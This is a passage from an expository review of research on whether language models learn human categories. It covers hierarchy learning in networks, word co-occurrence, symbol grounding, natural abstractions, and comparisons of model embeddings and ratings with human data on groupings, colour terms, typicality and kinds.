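H(Y | M) > H(Y | M, W)

The program then finds the reviews whose ratings the current factors explain worst and gives them to the language model, which proposes more factors. The cycle ends when the set of useful factors stops changing.

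A test like this can correct an inherited category. If a language model generated "storm" as a factor to explain the floods on the coast, the factor would pass at first, since storms and floods often occur together. If floods depend only on rain, "storm" would add nothing to the explanation and drop out once the model generated "heavy rain".

But the method can test only the factors that the language model proposes. Liu and colleagues prove that their method will eventually capture nearly all the relevant information if the model always has some chance of proposing a factor that removes at least a fixed share of what is still unexplained. If that share is 20 percent, ten successful proposals leave at most 0.8¹⁰, or about 11 percent, of the initially unexplained information. The proof doesn't cover factors that the model would never propose. Because every factor needs a description in words,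 the method might never test a pattern of pressure and wind that is hard to express in any language. Chalupka and colleagues' method could find such a pattern and leave people to name it afterwards.

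## The argument that learning a language brings its categories

The maps of Pacific winds and temperatures contained no words, so a program that found El Niño in them could not have got the category from people's descriptions. A language model, by contrast, learns almost entirely from text by people who had already divided things into kinds, so perhaps it can't learn their language without learning those divisions too.

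Del Rivo's *Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?*, an essay on whether advanced AI will think in ways that people can follow, raises this possibility. A language comes with an ontology, a set of kinds that its speakers take the world to contain, and a system that had really learned the language would have acquired the ontology as well. Del Rivo thinks that parts of this view are correct but does not argue for it. The argument can be set out in three premises:

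1. Writers choose words according to their categories. Someone who thinks of whales as mammals writes different sentences about them from someone who thinks of them as fish.
2. A learner that has to predict those words will therefore make smaller errors if it keeps track of the writers' categories.
3. Training that makes the errors small enough produces a network that represents the categories, even if the same network would have found other groupings in raw measurements.

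### Nine invented nouns

Suppose a text consists of short sentences such as "Daxes hum". It uses eight invented nouns and eight predicates, all equally often. Four of the nouns appear only with "hum", "glow", "float" or "sting", and the other four only with "dig", "crack", "hiss" or "fade".

The usual measure of error, −log p, is in bits if the logarithm has base 2. A learner that ignores the noun gives each predicate a probability of 1/8, so its error is log₂ 8 = 3 bits per sentence. A learner that knows the noun's group gives each of four predicates a probability of 1/4, so its error is 2 bits. Knowing the groups therefore reduces the error by one bit per sentence, as the second premise implies.

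A learner could also reach 2 bits by memorising a separate list of four predicates for each noun. The two methods perform differently on a ninth noun. After reading "Blicks hum", the learner with groups puts blicks in the first group and predicts their next predicate with an error of 2 bits. The learner with lists has learned only that blicks hum. If it starts as though it had seen blicks do each of the eight things once, it gives humming a probability of 2/9 and each other predicate 1/9. Its average error on the next sentence is 2.92 bits. After forty sentences about blicks, ten for each of their predicates, the error is still 2.13 bits.

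Lists also take more memory than groups. For a thousand nouns, a learner with lists would need to store 4,000 noun-predicate pairs, while a learner with groups would need a thousand group memberships and two short lists of predicates. Søgaard (2025), in *Do Language Models Have Semantics?*, makes the same point against the view that language models only memorise. Most models can store only a small fraction of their training text, so they have to predict the rest, and predicting it well requires some model of how things are related.

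Now suppose the nouns name kinds of pebble, and each group includes both large and small ones. A learner with a camera might sort the pebbles by size, but one with only the text has no reason to, since nothing in the sentences depends on size.

Real text also omits most of what a camera would record. Rothschild (2024), in *Language and Thought*, points out that *War and Peace* takes up about 3 megabytes, while thirty seconds of a very poor video call take up about 2.5. People who describe a scene keep the facts they care about and drop the rest. A learner might have needed some of the missing detail to form its own grouping.

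### From word counts to a hierarchy

Human categories are often nested. For example, robins are birds, and birds are animals. In *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks*, Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2018) worked out how a simple network learns such a hierarchy. The network receives an item, such as "canary", and predicts its properties through a middle layer. Each unit only adds up its weighted inputs, so the mathematics can be solved exactly.

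In one example, the network learns about a canary, a salmon, an oak and a rose. All four grow, the animals move, the plants have roots, and each item has one property of its own (flying, swimming, bark or petals). The more of the pattern in these properties a distinction accounts for, the sooner the network learns it. Saxe and colleagues measure how much a distinction accounts for with s, a singular value of the table of items and properties.

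In an example this regular, counting gives s. The canary has three properties and shares two of them with the salmon, so the animal side totals 3 + 2 = 5. It shares one with the oak and one with the rose, so the plant side totals 1 + 1 = 2. The difference is 3, and s for the animal–plant distinction is its square root, 1.73. For canary against salmon, the same count gives 3 − 2 = 1, so s is 1.

If the network starts out knowing almost nothing, the time it takes to learn a distinction is about

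t = (τ / s) ln(s / ε)

where τ sets the pace of training and ε is the tiny strength each distinction has at the start. With τ = 1 and ε = 0.01, the network learns to separate animals from plants by time 3.0, and the canary from the salmon by time 4.6. A network without the middle layer takes τ ln(s / ε) instead, which gives 5.2 and 4.6, so the broad distinction no longer comes first.

Between the two times, the deeper network represents the salmon as an animal but hardly distinguishes it from the canary, so its estimate that the salmon can fly rises before it falls. Saxe and colleagues compare this to children who believe that worms have bones, although nobody has told them so.

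The network also handles a new noun as the example requires. If it learns that a "blick" can move, and adjusts only the connections from "blick" to the middle layer, it places blicks near things it has already learned can move. It then predicts that blicks have the other properties that usually go with moving.

Some categories are too faint for the network to learn at all. Suppose a category has K members and L characteristic properties, among N things and F properties altogether. Each characteristic property occurs in a member with probability p, while properties otherwise occur with probability q. Saxe and colleagues define the category's coherence as

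C = [(p − q)² / (q(1 − q))] × KL / √(NF)

and show that the network learns nothing of the category if C is 1 or less. With 1,000 things, 1,600 properties, p = 0.4 and q = 0.1, a category with 40 members and 40 properties has a coherence of 1.26, so the network learns it to some extent. One with 30 of each has a coherence of 0.71, and is lost in the noise. The third premise can therefore hold only for categories that affect enough of what people write.

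This network learned from a table of facts about things. Nava and Wyart (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, show how a hierarchy can come from text alone. For each pair of words they compare P₁₂, the probability that the two occur near each other, with P₁P₂, what that probability would be if the words were unrelated:

M = (P₁₂ − P₁P₂) / ½(P₁₂ + P₁P₂)

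M is 0 for two words that occur together as often as chance would predict, and 1 for two words that occur together three times that often. Word2vec, an early program that learned embeddings by predicting nearby words, in effect builds the embeddings from a table of these values.

Nava and Wyart compared the values with WordNet, a database that links English nouns by the relation "is a kind of". "Bird" is one step from "animal", two from "fish" and four from "flower". On average, words separated by fewer steps occur together more often, and in their fitted curve M falls by about 70 percent with each step.

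They prove that if M is always positive and falls with distance in a regular tree, the embeddings reproduce the tree from the top down. The words are most spread out along the direction that separates the two main branches, apart from one direction in which all the words lie on the same side. In a tree of seven words, from "organism" down to "bird", "fish", "flower" and "tree", their fitted curve gives a variance of 2.71 along the direction that separates plants from animals, and 1.80 along each of the directions that separate birds from fish and flowers from trees. The variance is larger for the broad division because every word in a branch contributes to it.

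To test this, they took trees of 15 words from many parts of WordNet, including some about thinking rather than living things. Real word2vec embeddings lined up with the predicted directions far better than shuffled ones did, and so did the vectors that Gemma 2B, a small Google language model, uses to score possible next words.

This is good evidence that a hierarchy people drew up can be recovered from which words they put near each other, without any special mechanism for hierarchies. It is weaker evidence about how a modern model processes text, because Nava and Wyart left out ambiguous words and examined Gemma's fixed vectors for single words, not what the model computes from a sentence. Their theory also doesn't cover the training of transformers, the kind of network used in today's language models.

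### Words without things

The psychologist Stevan Harnad compared a learner that has only words to someone trying to learn Chinese from a Chinese-to-Chinese dictionary, where every word is defined only by other Chinese words. Bender and Koller applied this objection to language models in 2020, arguing that a system trained only on the form of language cannot learn its meaning. Xie and Alanwar trace the debate that followed Harnad's comparison.

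Merrill and colleagues stated the objection mathematically. They showed that the assertions in a text can be enough for a learner to imitate understanding if every expression has the same value wherever it occurs. If the value changes with context, there may be no procedure for learning to do this from assertions.

Piantadosi and Hill reply that meaning comes largely from how a system's internal states relate to one another, and text is full of evidence about relations. The learner in the example has never heard anything hum, yet it has the two groups, because a grouping depends only on which things go together. Lake and Murphy object that models of this kind come close to people's judgments of similarity but lack the perceptions, goals and beliefs behind the words. Both points can be right, because a learner might pick up from text that certain things belong together without being able to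 recognise any of them or knowing why people group them.

Søgaard thinks the relations among words can also connect them to things. Programs have matched words between two languages without a dictionary by lining up two sets of embeddings with nearly the same arrangement. If the arrangement of words is distinctive enough for that, it could also be matched to an arrangement of pictures. Søgaard calls this weak reference because it links words to another representation of the world, not to the world itself.

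How well this works depends on how symmetrical the pattern is. In the invented text, swapping the two groups would leave the pattern unchanged, so nobody could tell from it which group was which. A real vocabulary is much less symmetrical, but vision and language models match poorly on fine distinctions, which suggests that relations identify broad categories better than narrow ones.

Another reply relies on deference to other speakers, which let Putnam talk about elms even though he couldn't recognise them. He got the word through a chain of speakers, and a model trained on their sentences might belong to the same chain. The philosopher Patrick Butlin allows that this could be true of chatbots, which learn from what people tell them. One of his conditions is that a system must be disposed to stop applying a concept to something when it learns that experts don't.

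Søgaard finds it absurd to give chatbots this special status. If a model already conversed so well that training it as a chatbot changed none of its parameters, Butlin's view would imply that the chatbot understands language and the original does not, although the two are identical.

Søgaard also argues that being part of a chain can't be enough for understanding, because a model that had learned only that capital letters often follow full stops would have the same connection to the people who wrote its text. Evidence that a model has a category therefore has to come from how it groups things.

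### Representing a category and using it

The third premise is an inference from a network's predictions to its internal organisation, and Saxe and colleagues show that this inference can fail. They trained pairs of networks on the same data. When both networks began with small random weights, the similarities between items in their middle layers ended up nearly identical. When both began with large random weights, they gave the same answers, but their internal similarities differed. Two networks can therefore give the same perfect answers without organising the items in the same way.

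John Wentworth, an independent AI alignment researcher, gives an extreme case in the podcast interview *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth* (AXRP, 2022). A system could encrypt all its inputs and decrypt all its outputs, and behave perfectly even though its internal activity looks like noise. He doesn't expect training to produce such systems, because he thinks it favours solutions that still work when the data or the network changes a little. If he is right, the third premise depends on how networks learn as well as on how well they predict.

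A language model may contain an orderly hierarchy of categories without using it. Park and colleagues found that in a language model, the vector for "bird" is roughly the vector for "animal" plus a part at right angles to it. They thought this was useful because a model could then switch from "bird" to "fish" without changing the "animal" part. Nava and Wyart obtained nearly the same angles from their fitted curve of word co-occurrence, although nothing in that calculation uses the vectors to reason about animals. The angles are therefore poor evidence that a model uses the hierarchy.

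Rothschild gives a more general reason to think that models reason with human categories. He argues that only AI systems with extensive training on language can draw sensible conclusions across a wide range of subjects, and that they can because language is compressed. A description in words leaves far fewer possibilities to consider than a video does. If a model reasons by producing sentences, it works with the categories in those sentences. Rothschild sees support for this in newer models that write out long chains of reasoning before they answer.

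Xie and Alanwar take the opposite view, that language is for communication and thinking happens outside it. People with severe aphasia, who have lost most of their language, can still do arithmetic and algebra and work out what others believe. Xie and Alanwar also cite models that reason in images, or in lists of numbers never turned into words, and do better on several tasks than models that reason in words.

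A model that writes its reasoning in English could be doing some of both. It might attribute a flood to a "storm" while its choice of words depends on a finer distinction between wind and rain. To find out, researchers would have to alter the model's internal representation of the category and see whether its conclusion changes. Similarly, the philosopher Nicholas Shea, whose work Søgaard discusses, holds that a system's internal states have content if their correspondence to the world directly explains how the system succeeds at its task.

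### Human categories among others

A model that has the human categories may also have many others. *Asking without Telling* (2020) looked for unlabelled groupings in BERT and ELMo, two early language models. The method trains a small program to sort each case into one of several unnamed subclasses, using a model's embeddings, and then to answer a yes-or-no question based on the subclass. The resulting subclasses show which distinctions are easy to draw from the embeddings. Some matched categories that linguists already used, such as whether a name belongs to a person. Others, such as a division between large and small numbers, were not on the standard lists.

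The distinction between large and small numbers is familiar to people, but the same reasoning applies to unfamiliar distinctions. Training a model to predict text favors any grouping that reduces error, including one that no writer has noticed. The argument that models inherit human categories is compatible with this, since it requires only that those categories be among the ones the model learns. But the model may not rely on them, because a model with several groupings might use the human one only when it talks to people.

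Del Rivo gives three reasons why an advanced system might come to prefer unfamiliar categories. There may be many equally good ways to divide up the world, other categories may be more useful than ours, and the true structure of things may be very unlike the way people describe it. Del Rivo expects little change in everyday categories, because there may be no better way to pick out dogs than by the features people already use. Theoretical categories are more likely to change, as they have among people. We still use the category "dog", as the ancient Greeks did, but physics has replaced most of their theoretical categories.

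Other categories exist only because of a particular activity. Nobody would need the category "pawn" without chess, for example. Del Rivo expects advanced systems to invent such categories for their own activities.

### Whether the world favours the same categories

A model might have arrived at the category "dog" without learning it from language. In the AXRP interview, Wentworth divides his natural abstraction hypothesis into three claims: many different kinds of mind will converge on certain categories and quantities in the physical world, these are mostly the ones people use, and they consist mainly of the information about a thing that is relevant far away from it.

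The last part explains why minds would converge. A water bottle contains a vast number of molecules, but someone across the room needs only about six numbers to describe its position, and perhaps a few more for the lid. Noise wipes out the details of how the molecules move before they affect anything at a distance. Any creature that has to predict or influence distant things will therefore do well to summarise the bottle in much the same way. Wentworth acknowledged that he had not yet shown mathematically which kinds of mind would do so.

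Wentworth also argues from how quickly babies learn words. If a picture consists of a million bits, there are 2^1,000,000 possible pictures, and a learner that considered every way of sorting them into apples and non-apples would need about that many examples, whereas a baby needs one or two. He concludes that the baby must have a short list of likely categories before anyone says "apple".

This is a strong argument that language can't be the only source of a baby's categories, but it doesn't show that language only attaches names to categories the baby already has. Ten-month-olds grouped the same pictures together or separated them depending on the names they heard, so names can determine which of a few possible categories a baby uses.

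Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, ask when two minds must share a category. The philosopher W. V. O. Quine pointed out that two theories can make exactly the same predictions with entirely different internal structures. Wentworth and Lorell found two conditions under which a variable in one system can still be worked out from the variables in the other.

The first condition, mediation, is that once you know the variable, you can learn nothing more about one observation from another. The second, redundancy, is that you can work out the variable from any single observation. The temperature of a gas at equilibrium approximately satisfies both. You can measure it in any region, and once you know it, you can learn almost nothing about the motions of molecules in one region from those in a distant one. Wentworth and Lorell prove that if a variable satisfies both conditions, you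 can work it out from any other variable that satisfies mediation.

The groups of invented nouns satisfy both conditions exactly. One sentence about blicks reveals their group, and once the group is known, the first predicate doesn't help predict the second any further. So if a learner predicts the sentences correctly and has some internal variable that accounts for the connection between them, the group can be worked out from that variable, which proves the third premise for this small text.

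However, the theorem does not guarantee that the learner groups anything. The first sentence itself satisfies mediation, so a learner that merely stored "Blicks hum" would meet the requirement. Someone else could work out the group from what the learner had stored, but the learner would not have done so itself.

Real text is also messier. If one sentence in ten used a predicate from the other group's list, a single sentence would identify the group with 90 percent confidence, and three pointing to the same group would raise that to 99.9 percent. The theorem still holds approximately when the errors are small.

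The same mathematics applies to sentences and to gases, so it supports both inheritance and natural abstraction. If a category stands out in both text and the physical world, we can't use it to tell which explanation is right.

Invented groups avoid this difficulty, because a model can only have learned them from the text. Sobotka and colleagues' nonsense words therefore show that text can pass on a category, but they don't show how much of an ordinary category such as "bird" a model learns this way.

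Comparing communities would come closer to answering that. Suppose one community counts whales as fish and another counts them as mammals, but both write that whales breathe air and nurse their calves. Researchers could train one model on each community's text. Both theories predict that each model will use the word "fish" as its community does. If natural abstraction is right about whales, both models should still represent whales as more like cows than like cod, and rate a newly discovered fact about cows as more likely to be true of whales than of cod. If the writers' own division matters more, the models should differ on both measures.

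Political categories could provide another test, since Wentworth mentions politics when conceding that social pressure makes some words bad abstractions. Natural abstraction gives no reason to expect such a category in a learner that has never encountered the word. A model trained on political writing might still learn the category, since predicting what the writers say next would require information about whom they put in it.

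## Comparing language models with human category data

Most researchers who look for human categories in language models compare finished models with data that psychologists have collected from people. Some compare people's groupings and similarity judgments with a model's embeddings, which tests agreement in organisation. The developers must usually have released the model's parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it), though some companies supply embeddings from models they keep private. Other researchers give a model the same questions that people answered and compare the answers, which tests agreement in use. This method also works with commercial chatbots, so it covers newer and stronger models.

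### Groupings of familiar things

Shani and colleagues took their 1,049 items from two studies by Rosch and one by Michael McCloskey and Sam Glucksberg. People in these studies had rated how well each item represented its category. For instance, they considered a dress typical clothing and a Band-Aid much less typical.

The researchers put each item into the sentence "This is a ___." to get embeddings from a model's deeper layers. They then grouped the embeddings with k-means, which starts with a chosen number of centres and assigns each item to the nearest one. It moves each centre to the average position of its items and repeats both steps until the groups stop changing. The researchers set the number of groups to match the number of human categories.

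They measured agreement with the human categories by adjusted mutual information, which corrects for matches that would arise by chance:

score = (information shared − information expected by chance) / (maximum − information expected by chance)

Suppose a model has to separate four birds from four fish, and puts one bird and one fish in the wrong group. Its grouping shares 0.189 bits of information with the correct one, out of a possible 1, while random groups of four would share 0.115 bits on average. The score is (0.189 − 0.115)/(1 − 0.115), or about 0.08, even though six of the eight animals are in the right group. In a very large set, where chance contributes almost nothing, the same success rate would score 0.19. The models averaged 0.55 at their best layers, which is fairly good agreement, since that score in a very large set would mean getting about nine animals in ten right.

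Bigger models did not do better on the English items. BERT-large, an early model with 340 million parameters, scored 0.60 and matched or beat models a hundred times its size. Even word2vec and GloVe, which give each word one fixed embedding, came close to the best layers of recent models. This fits Nava and Wyart's finding that counts of which words occur together reflect a hierarchy of categories. Models also learn the groupings early in training. In OLMo-7B, an open model whose developers saved copies throughout training, the score rose from near 0 to about 0.45 in the first 100,000 of 557,000 training steps and rose slowly after that.

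Size may matter more when text is scarce or the relations are finer. When Shani and colleagues translated the items into Spanish, German, Italian and Russian, larger models did agree better with the human categories. In *Large language models converge toward human-like concept organization*, Christiansen, Gammelgaard and Søgaard (2023) compared 21 early models with embeddings built from Wikidata, a public database of facts. They rotated and rescaled one set of embeddings to fit the other, and larger models within a family usually fitted better. With one of the best pairs, more than 60% of words landed among the 50 nearest to the right place, out of 4,000, compared with about 1.25% expected by chance.

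Shani and colleagues report an average of about 0.45 for the input layers, but an appendix gives much lower input-layer scores for each of the three studies. BERT-large scores between 0.16 and 0.27, and Llama 3.1 70B scores below 0.04. The claim that models do better than chance may well still hold, but this discrepancy makes the size of the agreement at the input layer uncertain.

### Whether models compress better than people

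A category saves effort at the cost of detail, and Shani and colleagues tried to measure this trade-off with a score in which lower is better:

L = I(X; C) + β × spread

The first term, I(X; C), is the number of bits that an item's group reveals about which item it is. With N items in groups of sizes n₁, n₂ and so on, it equals

log₂ N − (1/N) Σ nᵢ log₂ nᵢ

Eight items in two groups of four carry 3 − 2 = 1 bit. The spread is the average squared distance between an item's embedding and the centre of its group, and β is the weight given to the spread.

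The models' groups scored better than the human categories at every number of groups tested, with β set to 1. Shani and colleagues conclude that models compress aggressively and lose nuance, while people keep "inefficient" categories that help them reason flexibly.

The comparison favours the models because k-means looks for the groups with the least spread in the model's own embeddings, and the score then measures the spread of the human categories in those same embeddings. Suppose a model places eight items on a line at 1, 2, 3, 4, 11, 12, 13 and 14. K-means separates the first four from the last four. People group the items the same way, except that they swap the items at 4 and 11, so their categories have more spread.

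| Grouping | Bits | Spread | Score | Score if all positions are divided by ten |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| K-means groups | 1 | 1.25 | 2.25 | 1.01 |
| Human categories | 1 | 15.69 | 16.69 | 1.16 |
| All eight together | 0 | 26.25 | 26.25 | 0.26 |
| Each item alone | 3 | 0 | 3.00 | 3.00 |

The human categories score worse here only because the model and the people differ on two items. If the positions came from people's similarity judgments instead, the human categories would probably score better. A human grouping could still do better than k-means on the first term if its groups were very unequal in size, but it could do better on spread only if k-means had failed to find the best groups.

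Another problem, shown in the last column, is that the score depends on the scale of the embeddings, because it adds bits to squared distances. Dividing every position by ten makes a single group of all the items score best, even though it doesn't change which items are alike.

Across 13 models, the score had no clear relation to performance on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge (correlation −0.20). Shani and colleagues take this as a sign that compression and ability are separate. But Conklin and colleagues (2026), using a different measure in *Learning Is Forgetting; LLM Training as Lossy Compression*, report that how close a model comes to optimal compression predicts its performance on many tests. The lack of a relation may therefore be specific to this score.

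### Colour terms

People's categories look efficient when researchers measure them in a space based on human perception. Zaslavsky, Kemp and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient human-like semantic representations via the Information Bottleneck principle*, studied how languages divide up colours. A language with one word for all colours is simple but tells a listener nothing, while a separate word for each of 330 colour samples would cost up to log₂ 330, or 8.4 bits. The trade-off between the two is

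F = I(M; W) − β I(W; U)

where M is the colour a speaker has in mind, W is the word, and U is the actual colour that the listener tries to recover. If each colour always gets the same word and all colours are equally common, the first term is the same as in Shani and colleagues' score. The second term differs. It measures how much the word tells the listener, allowing for the fact that people see neighbouring shades as nearly the same. Languages around the world turned out to be close to the best possible accuracy for their complexity.

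Imel and Zaslavsky (2025), in *Evolution and Compression in LLMs*, gave 39 models the same 330 colour samples and asked them to choose an English colour term for each. Most models received each colour as three numbers, its levels of red, green and blue. Gemini 2.0 and the largest Gemma 3 model came close to English speakers' usage, but many others drew fewer distinctions than English does. The test measures whether models use colour terms as English speakers do, and training on a great deal of English text was not enough to ensure this. In Olmo 2 32B, agreement rose only slightly during the main training on text, and most of the improvement came from later training to follow instructions.

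The models did worse when the three numbers for each colour came from a scale designed to match how similar colours look to people. This suggests that training had linked colour words to a common way of writing colours as numbers, more than to how colours look.

Imel and Zaslavsky used made-up words to test whether models would also form such categories by themselves. They gave a model some of the number triples with random labels such as "tovo", without mentioning colour in the instructions. The model then labelled all 330, and a sample of its labels became the examples for the next round. Within about four rounds the labels formed efficient systems, increasingly like those of human languages. People had done much the same in an earlier experiment. Gemini's systems covered the whole range from simple to complex languages, while Gemma, Llama and Qwen ended up with simple ones.

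Imel and Zaslavsky conclude that the models have a bias towards efficient categories and are not just repeating English usage. Gemini also did better than a simple program that grouped the triples by their features. But a model may recognise a colour from its three numbers without being told, because people often write colours that way. Imel and Zaslavsky say the lack of such a convention is probably why Gemini struggled with another set of items, circles with a line at some angle, when they were given as pairs of numbers. It formed compact groups of the circles only when it was shown pictures. Some of the bias in the colour experiment could therefore come from what people have written about colour.

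### Typicality

A model might group robins and penguins together as birds without representing which is the more typical bird. Shani and colleagues found correlations of only 0.12 to 0.16 between the input-layer embeddings of Llama 3.1 70B and people's typicality ratings, depending on the study the ratings came from. BERT-large reached 0.25 to 0.38 and word2vec 0.35 to 0.44. The correlations were usually lower in the layers that best separated the categories than in the input layers. For BERT-large, they fell to between −0.12 and 0.15.

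It isn't entirely clear what these figures measure. The paper's text describes the similarity between an item and the name of its category, but the table captions describe similarity to the centre of a cluster. These measures could give different results, since the word "bird" may not be at the centre of the cluster of birds.

Cosine similarity may also miss typicality that a model represents, because it uses every number in an embedding, including those that track a word's grammar or its other meanings. Suppose each embedding has only two numbers, the first tracking how typical a bird is and the second how often the word is a person's name. If "bird" is (4, 0), "robin" is (4, 3) and "penguin" is (2, 0), the robin is more typical by the first number. But the cosine similarity to "bird" is 0.8 for "robin" and 1 for "penguin", because Robin is also a name.

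Models show more of this knowledge when asked for it. In *Why Do LLMs Accept Generics?* (2026), researchers asked models how likely a member of a category is to have a feature, and how strongly the feature points to the category. The answers correlated with people's at 0.38 to 0.85 for the first question and 0.34 to 0.77 for the second, depending on the model. Neither question is about typicality itself, but in Rosch's account typicality depends on this sort of information. The weak cosine results therefore show only that one simple measure of organisation doesn't detect the knowledge, not that models lack it or store it in an inhuman way.

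### Concepts inferred from descriptions

Embeddings match people's judgments much better when researchers take them from a model that is working out which word fits a description. In *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave models a few descriptions, each followed by the right word, and then a new description such as "Earth's natural satellite", for which the model had to produce "moon". They took the embedding from the point where the model was about to answer. Because the description picks out a single meaning, this method avoids the ambiguity of words like "robin" or "bat".

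Their main model, LLaMA3-70B, had only been trained to predict text. It gave exactly the right word 80 percent of the time after one example and 89 percent after 24. The similarities among its concepts also became more stable with more examples. The researchers measured the similarity between every pair of concepts after a given number of examples and correlated the results with those after 120 examples. The correlation was 0.80 with one example and 0.97 with 24, so the relations among the concepts hardly depended on which examples the model had seen.

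The table compares these embeddings with those of FastText, an older program similar to word2vec.

| Comparison with people | LLaMA3-70B | FastText |
|---|---:|---:|
| Correlation with ratings of how similar two things are | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| Picking the odd one out of three | 52% | 43% |
| Assigning things to broad categories | 91% | 78% |

Random guessing would identify the odd one out 33 percent of the time, and differences between people limit any method to about 68 percent. LLaMA3-70B's accuracy is therefore a little over halfway between these two figures. The figure for categories is not comparable with Shani and colleagues' 0.55, because here the program started with the human categories and only had to assign each thing to one.

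These embeddings also contain graded knowledge. The researchers used them to predict people's ratings of things on 52 scales, such as the speed of animals, with a median correlation of 0.82. Typicality was not one of the scales, but the result makes it less likely that models store only whether something belongs to a category.

Xu, Zhang and colleagues compared the model with the brain using scans of three people looking at pictures of objects. For each small block of brain tissue, they fitted a formula that predicts activity from the model's embedding of the object. The predictions worked in many areas, especially those that respond to particular categories such as faces, bodies and places. The formula can give heavy weight to whichever numbers in the embedding improve the prediction. Successful prediction therefore shows that the embeddings contain the relevant information, as decoding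 did in the infant study, but it is weaker evidence that the model groups objects as the brain does. The similarity judgments are better evidence of that because the researchers compared the embeddings directly in that test.

The model differed from people most on colour, then on texture and shape. People born blind also differ most from sighted people on colour. Embeddings built from people's judgments explained more of the activity in early visual areas of the brain than the model's embeddings did.

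Among 67 open models, those that named more than 70 percent of the concepts correctly organised them similarly, while the weak ones differed from each other. The closer a model's organisation was to LLaMA3-70B's, the better the model did on tests of understanding and reasoning, with a correlation of 0.83. That could mean that a good organisation helps a model reason, or only that larger models with more training both organise concepts well and reason well. Xu, Zhang and colleagues caution that a model doesn't necessarily use these representations when it writes ordinary text.

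### Senses and movement

If models learn categories from what people write, they should be least accurate about what people seldom put into words. Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, using about 4,442 words that thousands of people had rated on 18 scales. Seven scales measured qualities not tied to a particular sense or movement, such as how pleasant or exciting a word is. Six measured how much people experience the thing through a given sense, and five how much they experience it by moving a given part of the body. The researchers gave GPT-3.5, GPT-4, PaLM and Gemini nearly the same instructions as the human raters.

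They then checked whether a model agreed with individual people less than people agreed with each other. The table lists the number of scales on which they found no evidence of this lower agreement.

| Model | Trained on images | Other scales (of 7) | Senses (of 6) | Movement (of 5) |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-3.5 | no | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4 | yes | 7 | 4 | 2 |
| PaLM | no | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini | yes | 3 | 0 | 0 |

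Agreement between the models' ratings and people's was highest on the general scales, lower on the senses, and lowest on movement. The pattern was less regular when all the scales of one type were combined to measure how alike words are. On that measure, OpenAI's two models did almost as well on the senses as on the general scales, while Google's two did about as badly on the senses as on movement. Because the ratings are answers to questions, these results only measure agreement in how models and people use words. A model whose ratings match people's poorly might still organise words internally by how they relate to the senses.

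Training on images seems to have helped. GPT-4 improved most over GPT-3.5 on scales closely tied to vision, such as how easy a thing is to picture, and a scale's link to vision accounted for 70 percent of the variation in improvement. For Gemini and PaLM, the figure was 26 percent. But the newer models also differ from the older ones in other ways, and the companies have published few details of their training. In the comparison with individual people, GPT-4 also closed almost all of GPT-3.5's gap on taste. Taste has hardly any connection with vision in people's ratings, so something besides images must have contributed to that improvement.

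### Abstract words

In *The Grounding Gap* (2026), Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou found that whether models match people better on words for things nobody can see or touch, such as justice, than on concrete words depends on how one asks. They asked 21 models to list whatever properties or situations came to mind for each of 293 abstract nouns, a task that people had done earlier. For art, someone might list a painting, a favourite concert or a feeling of awe. Another model then sorted the answers into four types: senses and movement, feelings and inner states, social matters, and mere associations between words.

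The newest models in these comparisons, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, all listed more word associations and fewer feelings than people do. No model correlated with people above 0.38 in how often it gave each type of answer for each word, whereas two groups of people would correlate at about 0.97. Larger models did no better, and the models resembled one another more than they resembled people. A second set of 235 abstract words gave nearly the same result.

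The models did much better when the researchers named the dimension and asked for a rating, such as how strongly a word relates to emotion. Across 751 nouns and 14 dimensions, the best model's ratings had a correlation of 0.76 with people's, against an estimated limit of 0.87. Larger models did better on this task. The gap between tasks remained on the 93 words that appeared in both, where models reached 78 percent of the human limit when rating and 32 percent when listing.

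Both tasks test agreement in use, so "use" covers more than one ability. A model can identify that people connect a word with emotion and still seldom mention emotion when it describes the word. Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning may partly explain this, since the lists from models trained only to predict text were moderately closer to people's. But those lists also contained many word associations.

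Chlapanis and colleagues also analyzed two Gemma 3 models with sparse autoencoders, which break a network's activity into many features, only a few of them active at once. For most dimensions, they found a feature whose activity correlated with people's ratings at 0.6 to 0.8, sometimes more closely than the model's own ratings did. When they held a feature for social content at a high level, the model listed more social properties. This shows that the feature can affect what the model writes, but not that the model normally uses it. Some features also responded to words outside their dimension, and both models come from the same family, so the researchers treat this part of their work as exploratory.

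## Whether models reason about kinds as people do

Airplanes have wings because of the kind of thing they are, whereas carrying passengers is just something they commonly do. The psychologist Sandeep Prasada calls the first sort of property principled and the second statistical. In *Principled and statistical connections in common sense conception*, Prasada and Dillingham (2006) reported six experiments suggesting that people draw this distinction, for example between dogs having four legs and dogs being brown. *Representation of Principled Connections* (Prasada and Dillingham, 2009) adds that a principled connection is not a logical one, since a dog that loses a leg is still a dog.

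English grammar doesn't distinguish the features that belong to being a certain kind of thing from those that such things merely tend to have, since "airplanes have wings" and "airplanes have passengers" have the same form. Prasada argues that nobody could learn this distinction by association, or recording how often things go together, and has suggested that an associative system could not represent it either. If he is right, and language models learn only by association, they could learn which features birds usually have without learning which of those features belong to being a bird.

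### The "because" test

The distinction might still show up in what people write. A reporter can mention an empty airplane in passing but would have to explain an airplane without wings. In *Failures and Successes to Learn a Core Conceptual Distinction*, Hu, van Paridon and Lupyan (2024) tested whether models learn the distinction from text.

In one study, 84 Americans rated 208 generics written by the researchers on a scale from −3 (completely false) to +3 (completely true). People gave "airplanes have wings" an average of 2.9, and "because they are airplanes, airplanes have wings" 2.6. For the statement about passengers, adding "because they are airplanes" lowered the average from 1.8 to 0.6.

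Principled properties also tend to be more common, so a person could pass this test by tracking prevalence alone. Hu and colleagues therefore asked people how likely airplanes are to have each property. When prevalence was held constant, the "because" ratings still separated the two sorts of property almost as well as before.

The researchers first tested six early models, including BERT and GPT-2. They used the cosine similarity between a thing and a property, such as "airplanes" and "have wings", in place of a truth rating. Principled properties were more similar to their kinds than statistical ones were, but the difference largely disappeared when the researchers held prevalence constant.

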